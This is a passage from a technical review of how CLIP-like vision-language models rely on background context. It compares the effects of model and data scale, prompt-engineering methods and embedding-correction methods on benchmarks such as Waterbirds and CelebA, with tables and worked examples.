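The largest model does best on every test, but only the UrbanCars results swing widely among the smaller models. A general bias towards one type of car probably explains why ViT-H/14 appears to depend so much more on context there than the models just above and below it in size. With only two possible answers, a small shift towards "truck" or "sedan" can greatly reduce accuracy on one group. ViT-H/14 had a similar problem on Waterbirds, where it tended to answer "landbird" on any background. CounterAnimal averages over 45 classes and compares the same class on two backgrounds, so such biases affect it less.

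If class preference is part of the explanation, changing the prompts should change the results. Sarridis and colleagues repeated their tests with ImageNet's 80 prompt templates, and the correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19. The new correlation is still weak, but others of that size are statistically significant in their analysis.

The link between model size and accuracy also depends on how many features are misleading. In UrbanCars, the correlation is 0.52 for pictures with no conflict, 0.49 where only the background conflicts with the type of car, 0.25 where only the other object does, and 0.16 where both do. Larger models thus do better on unusual backgrounds in UrbanCars, as they do on CounterAnimal. Sarridis and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at exploiting context, which becomes unreliable when several features conflict with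 the class. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the models also differ in their training data.

The effect of patch size can also be mistaken for an effect of model size. ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 have nearly the same number of parameters, but ViT-B/16 divides the picture into smaller patches. On CounterAnimal, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 loses 16.5 points and its ViT-B/32 loses 23.5. On UrbanCars, larger patches reduced worst-group accuracy in six of seven matched comparisons, by 6.8 points on average. Patch size made no clear difference on CelebA, perhaps because a face fills most of the picture.

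### Data size and curation

The findings on data size also seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues conclude that more data doesn't necessarily help, whereas Sarridis and colleagues find that data size predicts robustness better than model size does. One reason is that Wang and colleagues compared a narrower range of sizes, roughly 400 million to 2 billion image-text pairs, while Sarridis and colleagues' datasets range from 13 million to 12.8 billion. Wang and colleagues' datasets also differed in how they were filtered. Wang and colleagues left LAION-400M out of this analysis because they had used a model trained on it to select their photographs.

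The table shows their averages for some of these datasets. The averages cover different models, so small differences mean little.

| Training data | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool-13M (unfiltered) | 3.8% | 44.4% | 21.2% |
| CommonPool-128M (unfiltered) | 23.8% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| CommonPool-1B (unfiltered) | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| CommonPool-12.8B (unfiltered) | 74.7% | 82.1% | 60.8% |
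| DataComp-1B (filtered) | 77.3% | 81.1% | 62.0% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B (described as unfiltered) | 75.0% | 77.7% | 54.1% |
| DFN-2B (filtered) | 79.9% | 73.3% | 62.8% |
| DFNDR-2B (filtered, with reinforced training) | 78.4% | 78.0% | 78.7% |
| DFN-5B (filtered) | 83.4% | 86.2% | 77.0% |

For the unfiltered CommonPool data, almost all the improvement on UrbanCars comes before one billion pairs. Models trained on 13 million pairs can barely recognise anything, so including them strengthens the correlation with data size. LAION shows a similar plateau, with 60.3% accuracy for 400 million pairs and 62.2% for 2 billion. The two studies therefore largely agree that more data of the same kind brings little improvement on these tests above a few hundred million pairs. DFN is a possible exception, since accuracy rises by 14 points from DFN-2B to DFN-5B, but the models trained on them may differ in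 other ways.

Both groups recommend better curation of training data. On CounterAnimal, ViT-L/14 loses 9.39 points when trained on DataComp-1B and 15.96 when trained on LAION-2B, which is about twice as large. On UrbanCars, models trained on DFNDR-2B average 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to "curation alone".

That conclusion is too strong because DFNDR-2B comes from the project behind the MobileCLIP2 models, which changed the training method as well as the data. DFN-2B, a filtered dataset of similar size, averages 62.8%, so about 16 of the 25 points are a difference between two curated datasets. Filtering also makes no difference on UrbanCars between CommonPool-1B and DataComp-1B, which both average 62.0%, although it improves results by 23 points on ImageNet and 28 points on CelebA. Training the same model with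 the same method on filtered and unfiltered pairs would isolate the effect of curation.

Among the models in both studies, the ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B does consistently well. It loses 9.4 points on CounterAnimal, and its worst-group accuracy is 87.0% on CelebA and 84.8% on UrbanCars.

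## Can better prompts make the scores follow the object?

Changing the prompts is the easiest remedy because it leaves CLIP unchanged. On Waterbirds, replacing the two class names with species names raises accuracy by 11 to 25 points. More elaborate methods name the background in the prompt, choose a template for each picture or describe the object. Their results are less consistent, and adding random words to the prompt produces some of the same gains.

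### Species names instead of "waterbird"

Sahoo and colleagues compared "waterbird" and "landbird", which contain the names of the backgrounds, with the 200 species names from their background swaps. They combined the species' logits into one score per class:

ℓ_class = log Σ_s exp(ℓ_s)

where s runs over the species in the class. The best-matching species dominates this sum. They also tried a plain average, in which every species counts equally.

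| Model | "Waterbird" and "landbird" | Species, best match dominates | Species, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 70.6% | 84.5% | 69.5% |
| LAION-2B CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 61.6% | 86.7% | 70.8% |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | 81.4% | 93.8% | 80.1% |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 83.9% | 95.0% | 89.4% |
| LAION-2B CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 74.2% | 93.4% | 76.7% |

The species names seem to help mainly because CLIP can match a picture to a particular bird. If the words "water" and "land" were the whole problem, the plain average should have solved it too, but it gains only 3 points on average and slightly lowers accuracy for two models. The plain average is a crude test, though, because it gives dozens of species that look nothing like the bird as much weight as the right one.

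The worst group's error rate also falls when species names replace the two plain ones. Sahoo and colleagues report that, with the models abstaining on roughly a tenth of the pictures, it drops from 51.2% to 6.7% for SigLIP and from 57.2% to 30.6% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32.

Waterbirds results with the plain names therefore reflect both CLIP's use of the background and a poor description of the classes. A method that raises accuracy with those names may mostly be compensating for the poor description. Species names don't remove the background's influence, as the swaps showed, and they require a list of the species that can occur. But many people who want to classify birds would have such a list, so using species names is a fair baseline for more complicated methods.

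### Naming the background in the prompt

*PerceptionCLIP* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proposed stating the context in the prompt, as in "a photo of a landbird, on water". CLIP estimates the context from the picture, so nobody has to label it. Let s(y, z) be the score of the prompt for class y in context z. The method has two steps.

1. Estimate how likely each context is, by adding up the scores for all classes in that context:

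p(z | x) = Σ_k exp(s(k, z)/T) / Σ_z′ Σ_k exp(s(k, z′)/T)

2. Classify the picture separately for each context, and weight the answers by the probabilities from the first step:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · exp(s(y, z)) / Σ_k exp(s(k, z))

T is an extra temperature. Values above 1 spread the probability more evenly over the contexts, which helps when CLIP's estimate of the context is unreliable. An and colleagues usually got better results with T = 3 or 5. With T = 1, the two steps reduce to summing exp(s(y, z)) over the contexts for each class, which is close to averaging over many templates.

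The table shows invented logits for a landbird over water.

| Prompt | Landbird | Waterbird |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 25 | 26 |
| "on water" | 28 | 27.5 |
| "on land" | 25 | 25.5 |

Without context, CLIP wrongly predicts "waterbird" with a probability of 73%. With T = 1, the first step gives a water background a probability of 92%. The probability of "landbird" is 62% given water and 38% given land, so the weighted average is 60% and CLIP now correctly predicts "landbird".

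The example works because "on water" adds 3 to the landbird's score and only 1.5 to the waterbird's. If the phrase added the same amount to both, the margin would not change. The phrase plausibly adds less to "waterbird" because that word already implies water, but nothing guarantees this.

Adding context to the prompts improves accuracy only modestly on ordinary benchmarks. With a ViT-B/16, combining three kinds of context raised ImageNet accuracy from 66.7% to 68.8%, while the usual 80 templates reached 68.3%. On ImageNet-Sketch, combining four kinds raised accuracy from 46.2% to 49.1%, while the 80 templates reached 48.3%.

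An and colleagues also altered ImageNet's pictures in 13 ways, such as turning them upside down or adding fog, and described the alteration in the prompt. The correct description raised accuracy by 1.16 points on average, while a wrong one raised it by 0.57 and random characters raised it by 0.64. About half of the gain therefore doesn't depend on what the added text means.

On Waterbirds, the results differ widely between models. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

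| Model | No background named | "On land" or "on water" | More detailed backgrounds, such as "in forest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 35.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | 47.3% | 66.1% | 60.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 26.8% | 16.1% | 41.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | 44.6% | 44.9% | 61.1% |

The simple backgrounds clearly help only the ViT-B/32, while the detailed ones help all four models. But these percentages probably rest on very few birds. The unrounded figures for the ViT-B/16 are 26.79%, 16.07% and 41.07%, which match 15, 9 and 23 out of 56. The Waterbirds training set contains 56 waterbirds on land and the test set contains 642, so An and colleagues appear to have used the training pictures. Using them gives zero-shot CLIP no unfair advantage, but each bird accounts for 1.8 percentage points, and the ViT-B/16's apparent decline comes from six birds.

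On CelebA's hair-colour task, naming the person's gender in the prompt raised worst-group accuracy for three of the four models but lowered it for the ViT-L/14, from 77.4% to 74.3%. Naming gender, age and race together raised it for all four, by 0.1 to 8.6 points.

### Using the background prediction for training

In *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) concluded that naming the spurious feature in the classification prompt does not help. They tested CLIP's ViT-L/14 with four prompts that each combined a bird with a background, such as "This is the image of a waterbird in front of forest." Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 57.4% with these prompts, compared with 59.4% for prompts that named only the bird.

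This result is closer to PerceptionCLIP's than the two papers' conclusions suggest. For the same type of model, An and colleagues also found almost no change with simple backgrounds. Their gain came from the more detailed list, which Setlur and colleagues did not try.

Setlur and colleagues also tried prompts that told the model to ignore the spurious feature. They describe the effect as small, but worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 77.7% to 86.7%. Since CLIP can't follow instructions, the gain probably comes from some other effect of the new wording.

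The same model was much better at recognising the background itself. With the prompts "Bird in front of water." and "Bird in front of a forest.", it chose the right background for 96.3% of the pictures, and for 90.6% in the worst group. Setlur and colleagues use this in a method called Prompting for Robustness:

1. CLIP predicts the spurious feature, such as the background, for every picture in a labelled training set.
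2. The known class and the predicted background together divide the pictures into groups.
3. A linear classifier learns from CLIP's image embeddings. Training minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest loss, instead of the average over all pictures.

| Method | Waterbirds worst group | CelebA worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 59.4% | 77.7% |
| Linear classifier, ordinary training | 70.7% | 54.8% |
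| Prompting for Robustness | 91.1% | 88.1% |
| The same training with the true groups | 93.2% | 90.8% |

The predicted groups work almost as well as the true ones. The results also show that the image embeddings contain enough information to tell the birds apart on either background, so much of the zero-shot error must come from how the text prompts use that information. But the method needs labelled pictures and someone to name the spurious feature in advance, so it is no longer zero-shot classification.

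Setlur and colleagues explain the contrast with a simplified model of contrastive pre-training. Each text names either the class or the background, and the two usually occur together in the pictures. The text encoder learns the same embedding for both, so a prompt for "waterbird" works as a prompt for "water". If the core feature is also noisy, the image encoder gives more weight to the background. In this model, zero-shot classification does worse than chance on pictures with an unusual background for their class, while background prediction is nearly perfect. The effect is weaker in real CLIP, whose worst-group accuracy in the same study was above 50%.

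### Choosing the template with the widest separation

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, try to reduce the background's influence without knowing what the spurious feature is. For each picture, their method computes the scores of all classes under each of 80 general templates, such as "a sketch of a {class}." It then measures the separation of each template:

separation = max_y A(x, t_y) − min_y A(x, t_y)

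The template with the widest separation classifies the picture. In experiments with five models, this raised the average worst-group accuracy on all four datasets.

| Dataset | Plain prompt | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 36.7% | 44.9% |
| CelebA | 75.3% | 80.6% |
| PACS (photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches) | 75.5% | 81.9% |
| VLCS (photos from four collections) | 23.0% | 33.8% |

Part of the gain on Waterbirds doesn't require the selection rule. Templates picked at random from the 80 averaged 40.1%, which accounts for 3.4 points of the 8.2-point gain. For the ResNet-50, a random template (45.8%) and the average of all 80 (48.4%) both beat SAGE (41.3%). The rule makes a clearer difference on CelebA, where random templates averaged 74.9%, slightly below the plain prompt.

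Ye and colleagues justify the rule with a theorem about a picture whose background fits the wrong class, such as a waterbird on land. If both the picture and the prompt for "landbird" strongly imply land, CLIP gives "landbird" the higher probability. The proof assumes that the probability of "waterbird" is close to zero, which is almost the conclusion. They then argue that a wide separation between the two classes indicates less bias, because a biased template gives them similar probabilities. But in the theorem, the biased template makes the wrong class win by a wide margin.

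The formula has the same problem. With two classes, the separation is the size of the margin, whichever class is ahead. Suppose that under one template, the bird contributes 2 logits in favour of the right class and the background contributes 1 against it, so the right class leads by 1. Under a second template, the bird contributes 1 in favour and the background 3 against, so the wrong class leads by 2. SAGE would choose the second template because its margin is larger. With more than two classes, the separation also depends on the lowest-scoring class, which doesn't affect which class wins.

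Some templates may produce wide separations for nearly every picture. For two classes, the separation can't exceed the distance between the two prompts' embeddings, so a template that places the class names further apart has an advantage regardless of the picture. This could explain why a single template dominated the selection in each dataset. With ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds, that template was "a bright photo of a {class}." Ye and colleagues suggest that the neutral word "bright" helps CLIP focus on the object, but they did not test this.

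Their main evidence for the rule is that templates with wider separations had higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA, for all five models. They did not report this correlation for the other datasets.

Sahoo and colleagues' work on abstention provides a separate check. They measured confidence by the widest separation across the 80 templates and kept the roughly 80% of pictures where it was highest. If wide separation indicated a correct answer, the error rate on these pictures should have been well below the rate for all pictures. The table shows the results for Waterbirds with the two plain class names.

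| Model | Error rate, all pictures | Error rate, widest separations only |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 29.4% | 26.2% |
| LAION-2B CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 38.4% | 40.2% |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | 18.6% | 16.9% |

The error rate barely improves for two models and gets worse for the third. Separation was more useful on NICO++, where it reduced the OpenAI model's error rate from 16.7% to 9.8%, but the ordinary margin reduced it to 6.6%. On Waterbirds, a wide separation is therefore weak evidence of a correct answer, and so weak evidence that the score follows the bird. This check doesn't test SAGE's selection of templates, because it compares pictures, while SAGE compares templates for one picture.

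### Adjusting the prompts for each picture

*BiPrompt* (Gupta, Das and Sethi, 2026) adjusts the text embeddings separately for each test picture. One part of the method moves each class's embedding towards the average of all classes. The other part splits the picture into likely object and likely background. It then adjusts a few weights so that the prediction for the whole picture resembles the prediction for the object and differs from the prediction for the background.

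BiPrompt raised the ViT-B/32's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 40.0% to 66.6%. SEraser, an earlier method that erases background features, had already reached 65.3%, so BiPrompt improves on it by only 1.3 percentage points. The first part of BiPrompt can't explain the gain by itself, because moving two embeddings towards their average by the same proportion brings their scores closer together but doesn't change which is higher. Gupta and colleagues did not test the two parts separately.

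The starting points in these studies differ as much as the results. The table compares worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for CLIP's ViT-L/14.

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PerceptionCLIP, detailed backgrounds | 44.6% | 61.1% |
| Background named in the prompt (Setlur and colleagues) | 59.4% | 57.4% |
| SAGE | 27.6% | 47.8% |
| BiPrompt | 32.9% | 60.1% |

Before applying any remedy, Setlur and colleagues already had a higher result than SAGE's final one and almost the same as BiPrompt's. Small differences in prompt wording may partly explain this. Setlur and colleagues started with "This is the image of a landbird.", An and colleagues with "a photo of a landbird" and Ye and colleagues with "an image of landbird". The choice of test pictures and other details may also have contributed. A gain of 20 points over one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a method has reduced CLIP's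 reliance on the background.

### Does the content of a description matter?

Descriptions of the object seem a natural way to direct the scores towards core features. Menon and Vondrick introduced a popular version in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models* (2022). They asked GPT-3 for visual features that distinguish each class in a photo, then added each feature to the class name, as in "a hen, which has two legs". The class's score is the average over its set of prompts D:

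score(y) = (1/|D|) Σ_d A(x, d)

In the same year, Pratt and colleagues used GPT-3 to write whole descriptive sentences for each class. Both methods improved zero-shot accuracy, and the obvious explanation was that the descriptions named visual features that CLIP could match to the image.

*Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested this explanation by replacing the features with random words and characters, as in "A photo of a waffle, which has foot loud." The table shows the ViT-B/32's average accuracy on eight datasets.

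| Text added to the class name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.34% |
| GPT-3's features for the class | 58.56% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% |
| The same randomly chosen GPT-3 features for every class | 58.16% |
| GPT-3's features for a different class | 55.03% |

Adding random text to the prompts works as well as adding features generated by GPT-3. Roth and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to averaging, because the average embedding of several slightly different prompts containing the class name represents the class more reliably than the embedding of one prompt.

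The content of the descriptions still affects CLIP's scores, since features from the wrong class worked less well than random words and reduced accuracy below that of the plain prompt. On the bird and pet datasets, however, swapping the features made almost no difference. Roth and colleagues also found that a broad category could help without any averaging. Adding one where it applied, as in "A photo of a food: a waffle.", raised average accuracy to 58.96%, perhaps because it clarifies ambiguous names.

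Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024), in *If CLIP Could Talk*, looked for the descriptions that give the highest scores. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model, Mistral-7B, with a reward based on the affinity between its description of a class and pictures of that class. They tested seven CLIP-like models on six datasets, and in 33 of the 42 cases the models classified pictures better with the resulting descriptions than with the usual 80 templates.

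Many of these descriptions contained no information about the object. For OpenAI's CLIP on a dataset of flowers, 45% were phrases like "Click to enlarge photo of" followed by the flower's name. Of the informative ones, 64% described things other than the flower's appearance, such as where it grows. The proportions varied widely between models and datasets.

The reward partly explains this because it depends only on the score for the correct class. A phrase that raises the scores of all classes equally therefore increases the reward without helping classification. "Click to enlarge" probably matches web pictures in general. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues analysed only sets of descriptions that improved accuracy, but each set averaged 25 prompts per class, so the averaging effect that Roth and colleagues found may explain part of the improvement.

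Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024) designed a test that avoids this effect in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* Only one prompt per class contains the class name, and the others contain only a description, such as "crispy brown crust" for an apple pie. The extra prompts therefore can't improve the estimate of the name's embedding, so any gain must come from the descriptions.

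They also choose the descriptions more carefully. For each test picture, CLIP first uses the class names to pick a few likely classes. The method then uses a few labelled reference pictures per class to find descriptions that score higher for one of these classes than for the others. Compared with the language model's own assignment of descriptions from the same pool, this selection raised accuracy from 51.8% to 53.8% on a dataset of 200 bird species and from 62.0% to 62.6% on ImageNet. The content of the descriptions can therefore help if it distinguishes the right classes, but the gains are small and require labelled pictures.

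An informative description does not necessarily make the score follow the object. Ma and colleagues suggest "sailing through the air" to distinguish an albatross from a penguin, but this phrase describes what the bird is doing and would fail for an albatross on its nest. Naming a habitat can likewise improve accuracy on ordinary photographs but cause errors when the animal is elsewhere. Li and colleagues' concept descriptions avoid this problem by leaving out the surroundings.

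Most of these studies measured accuracy on ordinary test sets, where the usual context helps. Roth and colleagues also tested the prompts on unusual styles. On ImageNet-R, GPT-3's features lowered accuracy from 66.0% to 65.1%, while random text raised it to 67.3%. On sketches, the features raised accuracy from 40.7% to 41.1%, and random text raised it to 42.0%. Gare and colleagues' attributes for fruit also did not make CLIP less sensitive to colour.

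## Can context be removed from the embeddings without retraining?

Several methods partly remove context by correcting CLIP's embeddings, leaving its encoders unchanged. On Waterbirds, the best of these methods more than double the worst-group accuracy of zero-shot ViT-L/14. But the user has to supply the name of the spurious feature, a language model that can guess it, or labelled pictures, and a correction that helps one model can harm another.

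### A worked example with two coordinates

Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates, one for the object and one for the context. The object coordinate is positive for a waterbird and negative for a landbird, and the context coordinate is positive for water and negative for land. To keep the numbers simple, the vectors don't have length 1.

| | Object | Context |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of a waterbird on land | 0.4 | −0.6 |
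| Prompt for "waterbird" | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Prompt for "landbird" | −0.6 | −0.5 |

The picture's score for "waterbird" is 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.06, and its score for "landbird" is 0.06, so the answer is wrong. If we set the picture's context coordinate to zero, the scores become 0.24 and −0.24, and the answer is right.

Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, and none of them stands for the background alone. The context lies along some direction v, which mixes many coordinates. If v has length 1, the inner product ⟨x, v⟩ measures how far the picture's embedding x extends in that direction, and the following projection removes that part:

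x′ = x − ⟨x, v⟩ v

The method assumes that object and context contribute separately to the embedding, which fits Zaazou and Thomas's finding that CLIP's embeddings are roughly additive.

Removing v from a prompt t has the same effect on the score as removing it from the picture:

⟨x − ⟨x, v⟩ v, t⟩ = ⟨x, t⟩ − ⟨x, v⟩⟨v, t⟩ = ⟨x, t − ⟨t, v⟩ v⟩

In the example, the prompts would become (0.6, 0) and (−0.6, 0), and the scores would again be 0.24 and −0.24. Rescaling the shortened prompts to length 1 can change the result, but otherwise it matters little which side a method corrects, and the choice of v matters much more.

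### Removing context from the prompts

Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, find the direction by describing the context in words. They first measured the cosine similarity between class prompts and background prompts, and found that each class was closer to its usual background. "Landbird" scored 0.75 with land and 0.66 with water, while "waterbird" scored 0.65 with land and 0.70 with water.

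Their plain method removes all the context prompts at once. If the columns of a matrix A are the embeddings of those prompts, and I is the identity matrix, the projection is

P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

Multiplying a class prompt's embedding by P₀ removes its components along all the context prompts, which are a large part of the embedding. With a cosine of 0.75 between the land and landbird prompts, removing the land direction alone cuts the landbird embedding to 66% of its length. Much of what is lost is probably common to all prompts, such as the fact that they describe photos, but some of it may help to tell the classes apart.

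A calibrated version adds pairs of prompts that name the same class in different contexts, such as a landbird on land and a landbird on water. After a good projection, the two should have nearly the same embedding. The method therefore looks for the matrix P that minimises

‖P − P₀‖² + (λ/|S|) Σ ‖P z_i − P z_j‖²

where the sum runs over the set S of pairs, z_i and z_j are the embeddings of the two prompts in a pair, and λ sets the weight of the pairs. A formula gives the solution directly, so there is nothing to train. Besides applying P₀, it shrinks the directions in which the pairs differ. With λ = 1,000, the value Chuang and colleagues used, and a single pair of prompts 0.3 apart, the difference between them shrinks by a factor of 91.

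The table gives the worst-group accuracies they report.

| Method | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 39.6% | 45.3% | 75.9% | 72.8% |
| Plain projection | 48.1% | 61.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| Calibrated projection | 74.0% | 68.8% | 82.2% | 76.1% |

One of the two 61.4% entries is probably a copying error, because the average accuracies printed with them are also identical. *PRISM* (Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues, 2025) lists 45.3% for plain projection on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, which would mean no gain.

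Plain projection isn't reliable, since it lowers worst-group accuracy on CelebA for both models. Calibration helps in all four cases. It needs no images, but someone has to know the spurious feature and be able to describe it.

### Letting a language model name the context

*Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2023) introduces RoboShot, which uses a language model in place of that person and corrects the image's embedding instead of the prompts.

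1. A language model answers the question "What are the biased/spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds?" It might return "water background" and "land background".
2. The difference between the embeddings of the two phrases, rescaled to length 1, gives a harmful direction v.
3. A similar question about the true characteristics of the birds might return "short beak" and "long beak", which give a helpful direction u.
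4. The method removes each harmful direction with x ← x − ⟨x, v⟩ v, and then doubles the picture's component along each helpful one with x ← x + ⟨x, u⟩ u.
5. CLIP classifies the corrected embedding with the usual class prompts.

Subtracting one phrase's embedding from the other's cancels what the phrases share, such as the word "background", so the resulting direction is more specific to the contrast between water and land than a whole prompt's embedding would be.

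Adila and colleagues tested two of OpenAI's CLIP models and two other models that match pictures with text, ALIGN and AltCLIP. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after the correction.

| Model | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, after | CelebA, before | CelebA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.9% | 54.4% | 72.7% | 80.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.3% | 45.2% | 74.3% | 82.6% |
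| ALIGN | 50.3% | 41.0% | 77.2% | 83.4% |
| AltCLIP | 35.8% | 54.8% | 79.7% | 77.2% |

Most of the gain comes from removing the harmful directions. With ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds, removal alone raised worst-group accuracy to 50.4%, while boosting the helpful directions alone raised it only to 30.2%. On CelebA, boosting alone made both CLIP models slightly worse.

The result also depends on the language model. On Waterbirds, the ViT-B/32 reached 54.4% with ChatGPT's answers but only 32.4% to 39.9% with those of three weaker models. With all three, RoboShot still beat zero-shot classification on Waterbirds, but it fell below the zero-shot figure of 82.1% on PACS, the dataset of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Adila and colleagues' claim that RoboShot still beats zero-shot classification with weaker language models therefore does not hold on PACS.

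### Shifting every picture by the average amount

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models* (Lu, Chai and Wang, 2025) argues that projection distorts the embeddings because it removes all variation along the direction v. The paper's method, TIE, instead shifts the embeddings of all pictures with the same background by the same amount.

1. The text encoder turns a prompt such as "a photo with a land background" into a direction v_a, rescaled to length 1. There is one such direction for each background a.
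2. The average of ⟨x, v_a⟩ over pictures with that background gives the distance λ_a.
3. Each picture with background a moves to x − λ_a v_a, and CLIP classifies the result.

In the two-coordinate example, suppose pictures on land have an average context coordinate of −0.5. TIE would add 0.5 to that coordinate in each of them. The waterbird would move to (0.4, −0.1) and score 0.19 for "waterbird" and −0.19 for "landbird". A little of its context would remain because this picture shows more land than the average picture on land.

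The change in the difference between two class scores is the same for every picture with that background:

−λ_a ⟨v_a, t₁ − t₂⟩

where t₁ and t₂ are the embeddings of the class prompts. In a task with two classes, TIE therefore amounts to setting a separate threshold for each background. It makes "waterbird" easier to predict on land and harder on water, but it never changes which of two pictures on land looks more like a waterbird.

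This makes TIE less sensitive than projection to a badly chosen direction. Lu and colleagues show why with a simple model in which a picture has a context coordinate and an object coordinate, each equal to 1 or −1 plus noise. The next table shows one case, in which the noise has standard deviation 1, the classes are equally common, and the classifier gives the object twice the weight of the context. Its figures follow from the definitions of the two methods. The formulas printed in Lu and colleagues' paper give somewhat different values, but Lu and colleagues also conclude that projection is better only when the direction is almost exact.

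| Direction removed (context, object) | Worst group, no correction | Worst group, projection | Worst group, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the true context direction | 67% | 84% | 81% |
| (1, 0.5) | 67% | 67% | 73% |
| (1, 1) | 67% | 50% | 75% |

TIE requires the background of every test picture to be known. TIE* instead assigns each picture the background prompt that CLIP scores highest. A wrong assignment moves the picture's embedding in the wrong direction and can itself cause a misclassification. On Waterbirds, inferring the background this way lowers the worst-group accuracy of ViT-L/14 from 78.8% to 61.6%. On CelebA, where the inferred attribute is the person's gender, accuracy on the worst group drops only from 84.6% to 82.0%.

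Better background prompts might close part of the gap on Waterbirds, since the prompts used by Setlur and colleagues identified the right background in nearly all the pictures. Lu and colleagues also found that wording mattered. With ViT-L/14, TIE* reached a worst-group accuracy of 54.0% using the vague words "fluid" and "ground", 61.6% using "water" and "land", and 65.3% using an average over specific words such as "lake" and "farmland". They also trained a small network on 1,000 labelled pictures to recognise the background. Using its predictions, ViT-B/32 came close to TIE's result with the true labels.

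### Comparing each picture with labelled examples

*Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) corrects the scores without changing the embeddings. Its method, DAT, checks both how well a picture matches a group's prompt and whether it looks typical of that group.

1. For each group, such as waterbirds on land, the method selects n labelled pictures whose average embedding is close to the group's average. These are the reference pictures.
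2. For a new picture with embedding z, it finds the k nearest reference pictures in each group and computes a ratio D. Here d(z) is the distance from z to its k-th nearest reference picture, and d(o) is the same distance for a neighbour o:

D = (1/k) Σ_o d(z)/d(o)

3. A value well above 1 means that the picture lies further out than its neighbours do, so it is unusual for that group. The method divides the affinity with the group's prompt, such as "a photo of a waterbird in land", by this ratio raised to a power:

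corrected score = affinity / (D + ε)^λ

The small number ε prevents division by zero.

4. For each class, the method also averages the corrected scores of its groups with the affinity of the plain class prompt. The class with the highest score of either kind wins.

DAT needs class and background labels for every reference picture, but it doesn't need a background label for the test picture. A variant called DAT* uses CLIP to predict the backgrounds of the reference pictures, but it still needs their class labels because the formulas group the pictures by true class.

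Hasanebrahimi and colleagues describe DAT as zero-shot because it doesn't train CLIP. On Waterbirds, however, it uses 56 labelled pictures from each of the four groups, 224 in total, including every waterbird on land in the training set. The power λ is set to 10, so a 2% increase in D lowers a score by 18%. Affinities with competing prompts often differ by much less than that, so the labelled pictures may have more influence on the answer than the text prompts. A nearest-neighbour classifier using the same 224 pictures would show how much the prompts add, but the paper doesn't include one.

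The reference pictures don't all have to be assigned to the correct group. When Hasanebrahimi and colleagues assigned 15% of them to the wrong group, worst-group accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for all three CLIP models.

### The four methods from the same starting point

The table shows worst-group accuracy from two studies. The figures for the earlier methods come from Lu and colleagues, who tested them with the same class prompts. DAT's results start from the same zero-shot figures.

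| Method | What the user must supply | Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Class names | 41.4% | 31.9% | 35.4% | 73.4% |
| Calibrated projection | Names of the contexts | 55.0% | 58.6% | 64.8% | 77.7% |
| RoboShot | A language model | 54.4% | 45.2% | 26.6% | 82.6% |
| TIE* | Names of the contexts, unlabelled pictures | 61.2% | 61.6% | 34.1% | 82.0% |
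| TIE | The same, and the context of every picture | 71.4% | 78.8% | 53.0% | 84.6% |
| DAT* | Names of the contexts, reference pictures with class labels | 64.0% | 79.8% | 63.7% | 84.9% |
| DAT | Reference pictures with class and context labels | 75.1% | 83.3% | 75.1% | 84.9% |

TIE and TIE* need images to compute the average distance λ_a. According to Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, TIE's published code takes these images from the training set.

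On Waterbirds, more information generally improves results. On CelebA, the differences are small and the gain depends on the model. With ViT-B/32, for example, DAT's worst-group accuracy is 78.5%, slightly below the zero-shot figure of 78.9%. RoboShot's entry for ResNet-50 is uncertain because papers report different values.

The Waterbirds results all use the plain class names "waterbird" and "landbird". With species names alone, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 averaged 95.0% in Sahoo and colleagues' test, compared with 89.6% for DAT with a ViT-L/14. Without a test that combines species names with these corrections, we don't know how much the corrections would help when the classes are better described.

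### Learned projections and class averages

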